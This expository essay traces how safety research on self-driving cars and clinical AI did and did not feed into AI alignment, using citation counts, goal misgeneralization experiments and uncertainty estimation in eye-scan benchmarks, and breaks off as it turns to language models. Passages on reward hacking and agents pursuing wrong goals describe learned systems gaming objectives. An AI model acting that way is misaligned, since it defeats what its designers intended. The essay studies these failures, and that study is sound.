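# How Safety Research on Self-Driving Cars and Medical AI Did and Did Not Shape AI Alignment

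## Three research fields and the ways an idea can pass between them

Research on self-driving cars, clinical AI and AI alignment deals with machine-learning systems that can do harm when they go wrong. Machine learning means fitting a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Carmakers and medical-software firms have relied on it heavily since the mid-2010s. Over the same years, a largely separate group of researchers took up alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, even when the systems are more capable than their overseers. Researchers in all three fields encountered models that were confident and wrong, inputs unlike anything in the training data, and human supervisors who had stopped paying attention. Alignment researchers took some ideas from the people working on cars and medicine, and seem to have worked out others again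 on their own.

### What each field builds, and what counts as failure

A self-driving car turns camera, radar and laser signals into a description of the road and then plans a path through it. Researchers in this field work close to safety engineering, the older discipline of finding hazards, reducing risk and justifying safety in aviation, nuclear power, cars and medicine. They define failure by starting from a physical hazard. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mobile robot that must not collide with a human. Engineers turn this requirement into a check a computer can run by comparing the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser senses. Such a check is harder to write for a car, which would be of little use if it stopped for everything. It must stop for a pedestrian but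 only slow a little for a moving vehicle, and a laser cannot tell the two apart.

Clinical AI covers machine-learning systems used in diagnosis, triage or treatment decisions. Failures include missed tumours and false alarms that send healthy people for biopsies. Researchers usually identify such errors by comparing the system's output with a specialist's reading or a later test result. Clinicians often decide how to act on the output, so an accurate model can still fail in use if they ignore it or trust it too much.

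Alignment researchers study agents and, increasingly, general-purpose language models. They can record a failure even when nobody is hurt. One such failure is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want.

### Where they publish and who regulates them

Driving research appears at robotics, computer-vision and vehicle conferences, and in industry standards. Clinical AI research appears in medical journals and at medical-imaging conferences. Alignment research has had no comparable established venues. Much of it circulates as preprints, laboratory reports and posts on the Alignment Forum, a research website, where feedback is fast but, according to *An alignment journal features and policies*, very uneven and often short of expert review. The Alignment Journal, which began inviting papers in 2026, is an attempt to fix this. Its editors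 want results that don't depend on any particular model or data set, and for now they are unlikely to review work on human-AI interaction, the subject under which driving researchers study how a person takes back control of the car.

In principle, the three fields can meet at the large machine-learning conferences. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. The share on "AI safety", meaning work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Silva put work on robustness and uncertainty in narrow or deployed models in a separate class, so this growth excludes most research on cars and scanners. Each paper also received only one class, so the results don't show which papers belong to both.

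The fields also came under regulation at different times. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration treats much diagnostic software as a medical device, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration oversees vehicles. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. Manufacturers will have to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk by making a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Governments have begun to legislate for the most capable language models, but Silva describes the developers' own risk frameworks as products of internal design.

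The fields therefore also differ in how they check evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) compares alignment with safety engineering, and in its pilot study the coders found no independent verification in any alignment paper they examined. This was only a pilot, and a result can be right without an outside check. But the lack of such checks means that an idea from safety engineering can enter alignment without the inspection it used to receive.

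### A short timeline

- **Before 2015.** Research vehicles had used small neural networks for steering since the late 1980s.
- **2016.** Engineers at the chipmaker Nvidia trained a single deep network to steer a car from camera images. Late in the year a Google team reported a network that graded eye photographs for diabetic disease. In June, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out an agenda for preventing accidents in machine learning, illustrated with a fictional cleaning robot.
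- **2017.** Alignment researchers trained players of Atari games and simulated robots from human judgements of their behaviour.
- **2018.** The Food and Drug Administration authorised the first diagnostic system to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image.
- **2019 to 2022.** Training on human judgements reached language models, and in early 2022 OpenAI described InstructGPT, a model trained that way to follow instructions. In the middle of this stretch, in 2020, Waymo opened rides without a driver to the public in Phoenix.
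- **2026.** The United Nations rules came a decade after early predictions of widespread automated driving had failed, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) notes. In September the US Department of Transportation, in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, promised the first US standards for the competence of automated vehicles.

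Alignment research's shift from game-playing agents to language models has no single date, but two papers on the same problem roughly show when it happened. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran their experiments in arcade-style games and gridworlds, which are simple worlds laid out in squares. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) still used gridworlds but took two of their five examples from language models, one of them InstructGPT.

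### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, a pedestrian detector trained on summer streets will encounter people in heavy coats in January, though few appeared in its training data. The frequency of inputs, P(x), has changed, but a person in a coat is still a pedestrian, so the link from an input to its correct label, P(y|x), has not. Ferreira and colleagues use the term only for this situation. They treat separately the case of a dog crossing the road in front of a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street scenes. Cityscapes has no category for dogs, so the network cannot give a correct answer.

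A medical model can face a shift that nobody could see in any single image. Suppose a model reads chest scans, flags 90% of the patients who have a disease and clears 90% of those who do not. Its developers test it at a referral hospital where 200 of every 1,000 patients are ill. It flags 180 of the sick and 80 of the healthy, so 69% of its alarms are right. A screening clinic then buys the model, but only 20 of every 1,000 patients there are ill. The model flags 18 of the sick and 98 of the healthy, so about 16% of its alarms are right. The scans of sick people look the same as before, but a flagged scan is less likely to mean disease, so this case falls outside the narrow definition and inside the broad one. If the clinic also uses a different make of scanner, the model may no longer flag 90% of the sick or clear 90% of the healthy.

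Amodei and colleagues worried most about bad decisions of this sort that are silent, where the system gives no sign that anything is amiss.

### Incompetent and misdirected failures

A model can fail in an unfamiliar setting because it loses its skill. It can also keep its skill but use it to pursue the wrong goal, which alignment researchers call goal misgeneralization.

Langosco and colleagues showed the difference in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned something like "go right", which had earned full reward throughout training. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels,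 the agents went for it far more reliably.

Shah and colleagues showed both kinds of failure in a single agent taken from another team's work. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When Shah and colleagues flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it kept following and collected penalties, even though it could observe them. A stuck agent scores about zero, and this one scored much lower. Langosco and colleagues make the general point that an agent capably pursuing a wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states.

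They also give a formal test, which compares how likely the agent's path in the new setting, τ, would be if the agent were optimising for some reward, p_agt(τ), with how likely it would be if the agent were optimising for nothing, p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent scores low on the reward the designers intended and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). Shah and colleagues add the condition that the model must have been capable of the intended task in the new setting. Neither definition requires the model to represent a goal internally.

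The distinction affects the remedy, because more skill cures incompetence but not a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned estimate of reward. If the reward estimate is biased, a better model of the world can make matters worse, because the agent plans more competently toward the wrong goal.

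It is less clear how far this applies to self-driving cars and medical AI. A driving system that brakes erratically in snow is incompetent, while one that learned to follow the vehicle ahead, and follows it smoothly through a red light, would be misdirected. But much of the learning in perception and diagnosis consists of labelling images, where Langosco and colleagues concede that the two failures are hard to separate. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) goes further and holds that nobody can yet show conclusively that the published examples involve a learned goal at all. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) treats both failures as problems of robustness. Its examples include a stop sign printed on a shirt, which a car should disregard, and "competent errors", such as a digital assistant that can book a flight with a credit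 card but picks the wrong destination.

### How to tell borrowing from resemblance

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether an idea passed from one field to another, and they differ a good deal in strength.

| Evidence | What establishes it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Citation that carries part of the argument | The later work takes a concept, method or result from the earlier one, and its claim would fail without it | Whether the authors first met the idea there |
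| Citation in passing | The earlier work appears in a background sentence or a list of examples | Whether it affected the research |
| Researcher who moved | Dated posts or papers in both fields, with the same idea in that person's work on each side | If only the career is on record, whether the idea travelled too |
| Reused method or data set | The same equation, code, data or test procedure, with its source named | Whether both fields took it from general machine learning |
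| Independent rediscovery | The same core idea at a later date, with no citation and no known contact | Contact that left no trace |
| Influence in the reverse direction | A citation, move or reuse in driving or clinical work, with the alignment work dated earlier | The same doubts as for any citation, move or reuse |

Kochen (1987), in *How Well Do We Acknowledge Intellectual Debts?*, gives a usable definition of the strongest sort of citation. An author owes a substantial debt for a little-known concept, method or result without which the author could not have supported the claim. Most citations are much weaker. Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field*, labelled 1,969 citations in papers on language processing as either essential to the paper's contribution or only positioning it relative to other work. Just over half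 (1,021) were background citations, all of them positioning. Of the 365 that marked the use of someone's data or method, 98% were essential. These proportions are rough because the sample included extra citations of rare types, but a raw count of citations between two fields would clearly overstate the debt.

Sorting citations requires reading them in context. The classifier that Jurgens and colleagues built missed more than four in ten of the essential citations, partly because the words that show a citation's role are often in a neighbouring sentence. Human readers also disagree. *Scaling In, Not Up?* (Simons, 2026) revisits a 1975 footnote that credits one author with introducing a distinction and two others with having "reiterated" it. One of those two, the sociologist Nigel Gilbert, later suggested that this seemingly routine footnote could be an implied rebuke for failing to give credit.

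People who move between fields may matter a lot even if there are few of them. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg, 2025) mapped 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics and found that the links between the two fields depend on a handful of authors. Removing a few of them sharply increases the separation. The study did not cover driving or medicine, so it shows only that links between fields can depend on so few people.

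Independent rediscovery is the hardest to establish because it requires showing that one field did not get the idea from another. Kochen asked academics at one university about the articles they read, and on average they thought 30% omitted prior work that deserved a citation. Only 21 people gave usable answers, and academics are not neutral judges of who should have cited them. But even a much lower figure would make a missing citation weak evidence that a researcher didn't know the earlier work. Some ideas also become so familiar that people stop citing their source, which the sociologist Robert Merton called obliteration by incorporation.

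Merton also argued that most discoveries are, in principle, multiple. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) supports him with citation data, looking for influential papers that each displaced the same earlier work. It says, for example, that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed the double helix of DNA independently of James Watson and Francis Crick. But Watson had seen an X-ray photograph from Franklin's laboratory before he and Crick finished their model, and citation data don't record that kind of contact. It can also be unclear whether two discoveries are the same, a question *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) raises about the supposed simultaneous discovery of energy conservation.

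The dates when two papers first appeared can also mislead readers about which one borrowed a term from the other. The paper by Langosco and colleagues first appeared in 2021, but they took the term "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues, whose paper came out in 2022, and added it to a later version of their own.

Resemblance alone does not show that an idea passed from one field to another. All three fields adopted deep neural networks within a few years of one another, and these networks tend to be confidently wrong on unusual inputs. The fields also drew on the same statistics and many of the same textbooks. Groups that face the same problem with the same methods will often find similar solutions, whether or not they know of each other's work.

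## Who cites whom

Reference lists are the easiest record of borrowing to check, so this section counts references in several research agendas, the papers in which alignment researchers set out the field's open problems. A reference counts if the cited work is itself about driving or road traffic, about medicine, or about the safety of engineered systems such as aircraft, and each is assigned to only one of these groups. General statistics and control theory are excluded. A reference is "supporting" if a specific claim, figure or proposal in the agenda rests on it, and "background" if it only illustrates a general remark or describes a neighbouring field. Another reader would probably move a few references between these two categories.

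### The 2016 agenda

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came from researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. It sorts accidents by where the design went wrong and identifies five problems.

- **Negative side effects.** The designer rewards a robot only for moving a box across a room, so it knocks over a vase that stands in the way.
- **Reward hacking.** A cleaning robot earns reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes.
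- **Scalable oversight.** The designer can recognise good work but cannot afford to inspect it often, so the robot learns from cheaper signals such as whether any dirt is visible.
- **Safe exploration.** The robot has to try things in order to learn, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift.** Cleaning methods that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

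All five problems could describe a car or a hospital system, but only five of the paper's 170 references meet the rule. Two are about driving (Levinson and colleagues on an autonomous car, and Mitsch and colleagues on proving the safety of freeway traffic control), one is about drug discovery (Ramsundar and colleagues), and two are about aircraft.

None of the five citations is supporting. The car and the drug research appear in the opening paragraph as signs of what AI might do for transport and medicine. The other three appear together near the end, in a short survey of neighbouring communities. There Amodei and colleagues praise researchers of "cyber-physical systems" (computer-controlled systems that act on the physical world) for an "impressive and successful effort" to formally verify the US collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Formal verification means proving mathematically that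 a design always meets a stated requirement. But they add that this community had not focused much on modern machine learning, where such proofs are often not feasible.

This was a fair remark about proofs in 2016. A proof needs a precise requirement, and nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. But besides formal verification, safety engineers also analyse hazards before a system is built and investigate accidents afterwards, and neither requires a proof about a neural network. The 2016 list has no reference to either.

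The same survey gives more room to what the authors call the futurist community, the academics and non-profits concerned with superintelligent AI. It cites eleven works in its paragraph on them, against three for cyber-physical systems. It makes much the same complaint there, that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of these non-profits, had done little on modern machine learning. So the authors kept some distance from both communities, but they seem to have known the futurists' writing much better.

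### Debts that the count misses

Two papers that the rule excludes matter more to the 2016 agenda than the five it includes. Both papers, one by Lygeros, Tomlin and Sastry and the other by Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, are about reachability analysis, a method from control theory. An engineer starts with a cautious controller known to be safe and works out every state from which it could still bring the system back to safety. Inside that set, a more ambitious controller can operate without restriction. Amodei and colleagues cite the two papers in four places. They use the method as a model for limiting side effects and as a way for a system to act conservatively when its input is unfamiliar. To their knowledge, nobody had yet combined reachability analysis with methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Adding these two papers would raise the count to seven of 170, with two supporting.

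Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the agenda, had published a paper with the roboticist Russ Tedrake in 2012 on verifying that a randomly disturbed system behaves safely for a limited time. The agenda cites that paper in proposing that a learning agent explore only where mistakes are recoverable, such as when a quadcopter is flying far from the ground. It describes the idea only as one that "seems related" to the paper. Steinhardt had still worked on the problem in both fields, though his earlier work was in robot control, not cars or medicine.

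A search of titles would miss one influence from medicine. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate how often each of several observers is wrong when nobody knows the right answer. They developed it for patient records, where doctors may disagree about the same patient. Amodei and colleagues cite the paper among methods for estimating a model's error rate on new, unlabelled data. By 2016 the method was part of general machine learning, and nothing suggests that Amodei and colleagues thought of it as medical.

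The same paper openly borrows a method from econometrics, whereas it takes examples from the literature on cars, medicine and aircraft. Suppose an outcome follows y = ⟨w\*, x⟩ + v, where x is the input, w\* is a set of fixed weights and v is noise that averages zero for every x. An analyst can recover w\* without assuming anything else about the noise, and w\* remains the best predictor (in squared error) even if the inputs later change. Amodei and colleagues generalise from this example to models that specify only part of a distribution. They credit economists with most of the historical development of such models and cite seven works for it. One of the seven is a chapter on networks from a handbook of economic sociology, probably cited because two authors called Powell were mixed up.

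### Later agendas

Hendrycks and colleagues published their agenda five years later, and two of the four authors, Steinhardt and John Schulman, had co-written the first one. By the same rule, 13 of the later agenda's 210 references count, and nine of these are supporting.

The two supporting references on driving are recordings of talks, one from Tesla's AI Day in 2021 and the other a 2019 lecture by Drago Anguelov of Waymo. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Tesla's talk as evidence that enormous amounts of driving data had not solved the problem of rare situations on the road, and they cite both talks as a precedent for testing models on simulated rare events. A database that indexes only papers would miss this link. The third driving reference, on planting a hidden fault in a learned traffic-control system, is one example among several.

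On the medical side, a paper about reading chest X-rays is cited as an example in the opening sentence. Cvach's review of alarm fatigue among hospital staff matters more, because it supports the argument that anomaly detectors should raise few false alarms.

The main change since 2016 is in safety engineering, which went from two references to eight. Some of them carry real weight:

- Frola and Miller, in a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense, observed that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in development. The agenda uses this figure to argue that safety research on machine learning should not wait. The same sentence cites Nancy Leveson's textbook *Engineering a Safer World*, so the figure may have arrived by way of her.
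- Three references concern the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months and killed 346 people. They support the claim that competition leads companies to take shortcuts on safety.
- A chapter from a management book, on organisations that run dangerous systems with few accidents, supports the agenda's case for monitoring.

The two background references are a report on strengthening buildings against earthquakes and a handbook of failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part could fail and what would follow. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the handbook to argue against relying on older methods. They write that safety methods for electromechanical hardware did not carry over to the new problems of software, so methods for software should not be expected to carry over to machine learning. Their reasons are that nobody can read a network's weights as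 instructions, trace an error to one module, or remove it with a short patch.

This is a good argument against methods that examine a system part by part. It is weaker against Leveson's approach, which she designed for complex systems full of software and which covers the organisation running them as well as the components. The agenda cites her book once, for the point about early decisions, and does not discuss her method.

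Two more references are debatable, and counting both would bring the total to 15. One is Thomas Dietterich's article on robust AI and robust human organisations. The other is James Hedlund's paper on whether people take more risks when regulations make them safer.

The larger debts have no reference at all. One figure in the agenda is a "Swiss cheese model" of safety research, with each line of research drawn as a slice. The psychologist James Reason made this picture famous in the study of accidents: every layer of defence has holes, and harm gets through when the holes line up. His name is not in the reference list. In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues also break risk down in a way familiar from safety engineering:

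risk = prevalence of the hazard × exposure to it × harm it does

The 2021 agenda uses a wet floor to illustrate how hazard, exposure and vulnerability contribute to risk. A fan dries the floor sooner, a warning sign keeps people off it, and a young adult who slips is hurt less than an elderly one. The agenda's main divisions follow the same scheme: robustness makes a system less vulnerable to hazards, monitoring reduces its exposure to them, alignment makes the system itself less hazardous, and "systemic safety" deals with hazards in its surroundings. The agenda cites no source for this scheme either, although it credits the Department of Defense with a related list of risk types, which it adapted. This looks like what Merton called obliteration by incorporation, in which an idea becomes so widely accepted that people stop citing its source. Safety engineering therefore shaped the agenda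 more than eight references would suggest.

*AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) is a survey rather than an agenda, meant to cover nearly every major line of research in the field. Of the first 477 entries in its alphabetical reference list (Abbass to Michael), eight meet the rule. Three of these are about driving. Two of the three deal with ethics rather than engineering, including the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The third, by Knox and colleagues, is about designing rewards for driving. Another three entries are about medicine, including one by Caruana and colleagues on a model that predicts the risk of dying from pneumonia.

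The last two are on safety engineering. One is about factory robots that work beside people. The other, by Koessler and Schuett, reviews risk-assessment techniques from other safety-critical industries for companies building highly capable AI. An alignment researcher can learn the techniques from it without reading an engineering textbook.

Keywords would have been a poor guide to this list. A search for "medicine" finds a paper about teaching a robot to open medicine bottles, and a search for "driving" or "vehicle" misses the Moral Machine.

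| Source | References examined | Driving | Medicine | Safety engineering | Share | Supporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | 170 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.9% | 0 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 210 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 6.2% | 9 |
| Ji and colleagues | first 477 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.7% | not classified |

There is no sign that the share grew steadily as the field matured, though the numbers are too small to establish a trend and a survey naturally cites more widely than an agenda does. Ji and colleagues describe alignment as a field with a shared goal but no shared method, which should leave it open to outsiders. For future directions, they recommend two outside methods, social simulation and game theory, and do not mention safety engineering.

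### Driving and medicine cite alignment

Driving research also drew on alignment. In 2017 Rowan McAllister, Yarin Gal, Alex Kendall and colleagues published *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. The title echoes the 2016 agenda, which the paper cites, but its proposed remedy came from research on uncertainty in neural networks. In that agenda, Amodei and colleagues had already cited Gal's work with Zoubin Ghahramani on estimating a deep network's uncertainty, and suggested using such estimates to make learning agents more careful about risk. The driving researchers seem to have borrowed a way of presenting their problems from alignment rather than a technique.

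*Artificial Intelligence, Bias and Clinical Safety* (Challen, Denny, Pitt and colleagues, 2019) takes more from the 2016 agenda. It groups the hazards of medical AI by how soon clinicians were likely to meet them, and it includes all five of the agenda's problems. Distributional shift is among the short-term hazards, and negative side effects, reward hacking, unsafe exploration and unscalable oversight are among the long-term ones. Between them are problems drawn from clinical practice, such as staff growing complacent about automation. By the rule used above, this is a supporting citation, since a good part of the framework would be missing without the agenda.

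Four of the five borrowed problems describe systems that keep learning or choose treatments on their own, and few hospitals had such systems in 2019. The fifth, distributional shift, was the only one that mattered immediately for diagnostic tools already in use, and alignment researchers had not discovered it. The 2016 agenda cites a statistical paper on the subject by Hidetoshi Shimodaira and a 2009 book called *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. Clinical researchers could easily have learned of the idea from those works. Reward hacking is more likely to have reached medicine through alignment research.

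### What the network studies measure

Reading individual citations does not show how much traffic there is overall. Studies of whole networks might, but the existing ones ask different questions.

Roytburg's map of AI safety and AI ethics began with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences. Four were general AI and machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and AAAI), five covered language processing, and three specialised in ethics, fairness or security. A keyword search followed by a language model narrowed these papers to 6,442. Papers that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords counted as pure ethics, and 609 matched both. The study then linked authors who had written together, and 83.1% of these links were within one community.

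This figure needs some care. The study also reports that 73.5% of safety researchers' ties were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties were with others in ethics. The three percentages are exactly consistent if every tie counted joins two people labelled either safety or ethics. But 51% of the authors in the network had a mixed record, so they must have been left out or assigned to one side, and they are the people most likely to connect the two fields. The division is still real, because if authors without a mixed record had chosen collaborators regardless of field, only about half of their ties would have stayed within one community.

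The evidence that a few people connect the fields is weaker than it first appears. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics, but they still lay on 52.9% when Roytburg shuffled the field labels at random. Most of this concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, not from the two fields. Removing the 100 best-connected authors raised the share of ties that stayed within one community only from 83.1% to 85.8%, and removing 400 raised it to 90.7%.

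The choice of conferences is the first obstacle to tracing links between alignment and driving or medicine. The twelve include no robotics, computer-vision, vehicle or medical-imaging conference, and no medical journal. Roytburg also excluded preprints, where much alignment research appears. A driving researcher who published at one of the twelve could be classified under safety, because "autonomous systems" is one of the safety keywords. The network also leaves out anyone with only one paper in the collection, which cut the number of authors from 20,690 to 4,564. This would exclude a carmaker's engineer whose only paper in the collection was written with an alignment group.

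The second obstacle is that co-authorship data don't show who cites whom. Roytburg chose co-authorship because citations are a noisy sign of influence, and acknowledges that it measures social separation, which doesn't mean that no ideas are exchanged. McAllister and colleagues could cite the 2016 agenda without knowing anyone who wrote it, and a co-authorship network would not show that connection.

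In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined clusters of papers that cite one another heavily, on robustness, interpretability and learning rewards from people. These areas are topics rather than research communities, so a paper on road signs and a paper on language models can both belong to a robustness cluster. The size of the cluster therefore does not show whether researchers working on one subject read papers on the other.

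To measure citation between the fields directly, a researcher would start with separate collections of driving, clinical and alignment papers, including preprints and technical reports. The researcher would then count the citations from each field to the others, compare the counts with those expected from the size of each field, and separate passing citations from those that an argument relies on.

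## Uncertainty estimates, from road scenes and eye scans to language models

Yarin Gal and his doctoral supervisor at Cambridge, Zoubin Ghahramani, developed the uncertainty method that Amodei and colleagues cited in 2016. Gal and various colleagues later applied it, or similar ideas, to road scenes, skin lesions and eye scans, and then to language models. Because the papers share authors, readers can trace what the researchers kept and dropped at each step.

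### Monte Carlo dropout

A network that classifies images usually ends with a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. People often read the largest of these numbers as the network's confidence. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) explains why this is a mistake. Training constrains the scores only where there are data. Far from the data, the scores can become very large, and the softmax turns a large score into a probability near 1, so the network can appear certain about an input unlike anything in its training set.

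Their remedy uses dropout, a common training technique in which the computer switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. Engineers normally turn dropout off once training is over. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on:

1. Run the input through the network with a random set of units switched off, and record the class probabilities.
2. Repeat this T times, with a new random set each time.
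3. Average the T results to get the prediction.
4. Measure how far the T results differ from one another.

Each pass uses a slightly different network, and so a slightly different explanation of the training data. Most of the paper is a proof that dropout training approximates Bayesian inference, which keeps a whole distribution over possible network weights instead of a single best setting. The random passes are samples from that distribution. The method appealed to practitioners because it works on any network already trained with dropout.

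Let p_t(c) be the probability of class c on pass t, and p̄(c) the average over all passes. The total uncertainty is the predictive entropy:

H = −Σ_c p̄(c) ln p̄(c)

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and highest when the classes share it equally. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. But H mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input itself, and more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. To isolate the epistemic part, researchers subtract the average entropy of the individual passes, which leaves the mutual information between the prediction and the weights:

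I = H − (1/T) Σ_t H_t, where H_t = −Σ_c p_t(c) ln p_t(c)

Suppose a network checks two eye photographs for disease. The first is blurred, and every pass gives disease a probability of 0.5, so H and each H_t are 0.69 nats and I is zero. The second is sharp but unusual. Half of the passes give disease a probability of 0.99 and the other half give 0.01. The average is still 0.5, so H is still 0.69, but each H_t is only 0.06, which makes I 0.64. A better photograph might settle the first case, while the second needs more training examples.

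This method is not specific to cars or medicine. Gal and Ghahramani used a post office sorting letters and a nuclear power plant as examples of where a model might pass an input it is uncertain about to a person.

### Through the stages of a self-driving car

In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), Kendall and Gal estimated both kinds of uncertainty in labelling every pixel of a scene and in judging depth, two tasks that matter for driving. That same year, they worked with Rowan McAllister and others on how the rest of a car's software should use such estimates.

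*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, by McAllister, Gal and colleagues, begins with the first death in a car with an assisted-driving system. The perception software mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky and passed the error to the software that planned the car's motion. The paper divides a car's software into perception, prediction and decision, and proposes that each stage pass the next a probability distribution instead of a single answer.

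Their example is a car approaching an intersection while an oncoming car prepares to turn across its path. The perception stage detects the other car but misses that it is in the turning lane with its indicator flashing. As an invented illustration, suppose perception gives a 30% chance that the other car is in the turning lane, that cars in that lane cross 90% of the time, and that other cars do so 2% of the time. Conventional software would keep only the likelier answer, "not in the turning lane", and pass on a 2% risk. Under the proposal, the prediction stage would also receive the 30% and calculate a risk of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 28%, which gives the decision stage good reason to brake.

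This was a proposal illustrated with a hypothetical scene, and McAllister and colleagues acknowledged several obstacles. Passing on uncertainty as a set of samples might be too slow for a moving car. They knew of no research on predicting traffic from uncertain inputs. Existing approximations could also understate a model's uncertainty. They doubted that ensembles (sets of separately trained networks) could replace these methods, because the resulting estimates could not always be combined meaningfully along the chain.

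*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes epistemic uncertainty as a measure of "familiarity", or how close a new scene is to earlier ones, which detectors of unfamiliar inputs also try to measure. For this it draws on Gal's doctoral thesis and his work with Kendall. The paper cites the 2016 alignment agenda for a different point, close to the idea of reward hacking: it is hard to specify metrics and loss functions without unintended consequences.

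### Eye scans from another country

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2021), Band, Rudner, senior author Gal and colleagues used the disease to test whether uncertainty estimates would help in a clinic. The models had to separate eyes with moderate or worse disease, which guidelines say an eye specialist should see, from eyes with mild disease or none.

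The test imitates referral to an expert. The researchers refer the images the model is most uncertain about and score the model only on the rest. They then raise the share of referred images step by step. If the model makes more errors when it is more uncertain, its results on the remaining images should keep improving.

They did this under two kinds of distribution shift. In the first, they trained models on 33,545 images showing at most moderate disease and tested them on 3,524 severe cases. Once Monte Carlo dropout had referred about half the images to the expert, it made no errors on the rest. An ordinary network had to refer nearly 20% more to achieve the same result. Several more elaborate Bayesian methods did worse than the ordinary network.

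In the second, they trained on 35,126 images from the United States and tested on 2,929 from India, which came from different patients and cameras. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Method | US images, none referred | US images, 70% referred | Indian images, none referred | Indian images, 50% referred | Indian images, 70% referred |
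|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.4 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 80.1 | 55.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.4 | 97.4 | 94.0 | 87.4 | 65.3 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 90.3 | 95.0 | 94.2 | 91.2 | 67.4 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 83.3 | 88.2 | 91.4 | 93.8 | 93.0 |

With no referral, every method in the table scored higher on the Indian images than on the American ones. Sending the uncertain cases to an expert then lowered most methods' scores, which means that many of their remaining mistakes were confident ones. A hospital that checked only the scores without referral would miss this and conclude that the software worked well on the new images. Mean-field variational inference, which gives each weight its own bell-shaped distribution, did best with referral, although it had the lowest scores of the four on American images.

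AUC may overstate the damage, since the images left after referral can be an unbalanced mix of sick and healthy eyes. The results look less bad when measured by plain accuracy. When the expert took 70% of the cases, accuracy for Monte Carlo dropout rose from 86.8% to 88.2% on the Indian images and from 90.9% to 98.1% on the American images. By either measure, a clinic in India would have gained very little from a great deal of specialists' time.

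Band and colleagues cite the 2016 agenda, so a citation index would link their paper to alignment. But the citation appears in a list of works that apply Bayesian deep learning to autonomous driving, which the agenda does not do. They may have confused the agenda with the paper by McAllister and colleagues, which has a similar title.

### From images to sentences

The benchmark extended a smaller one from 2019 by Angelos Filos, Sebastian Farquhar, Gal and others. Farquhar also helped with the code for the 2021 version. In 2023 he and Gal, both now at Oxford, joined Lorenz Kuhn in publishing a method for estimating uncertainty in language models.

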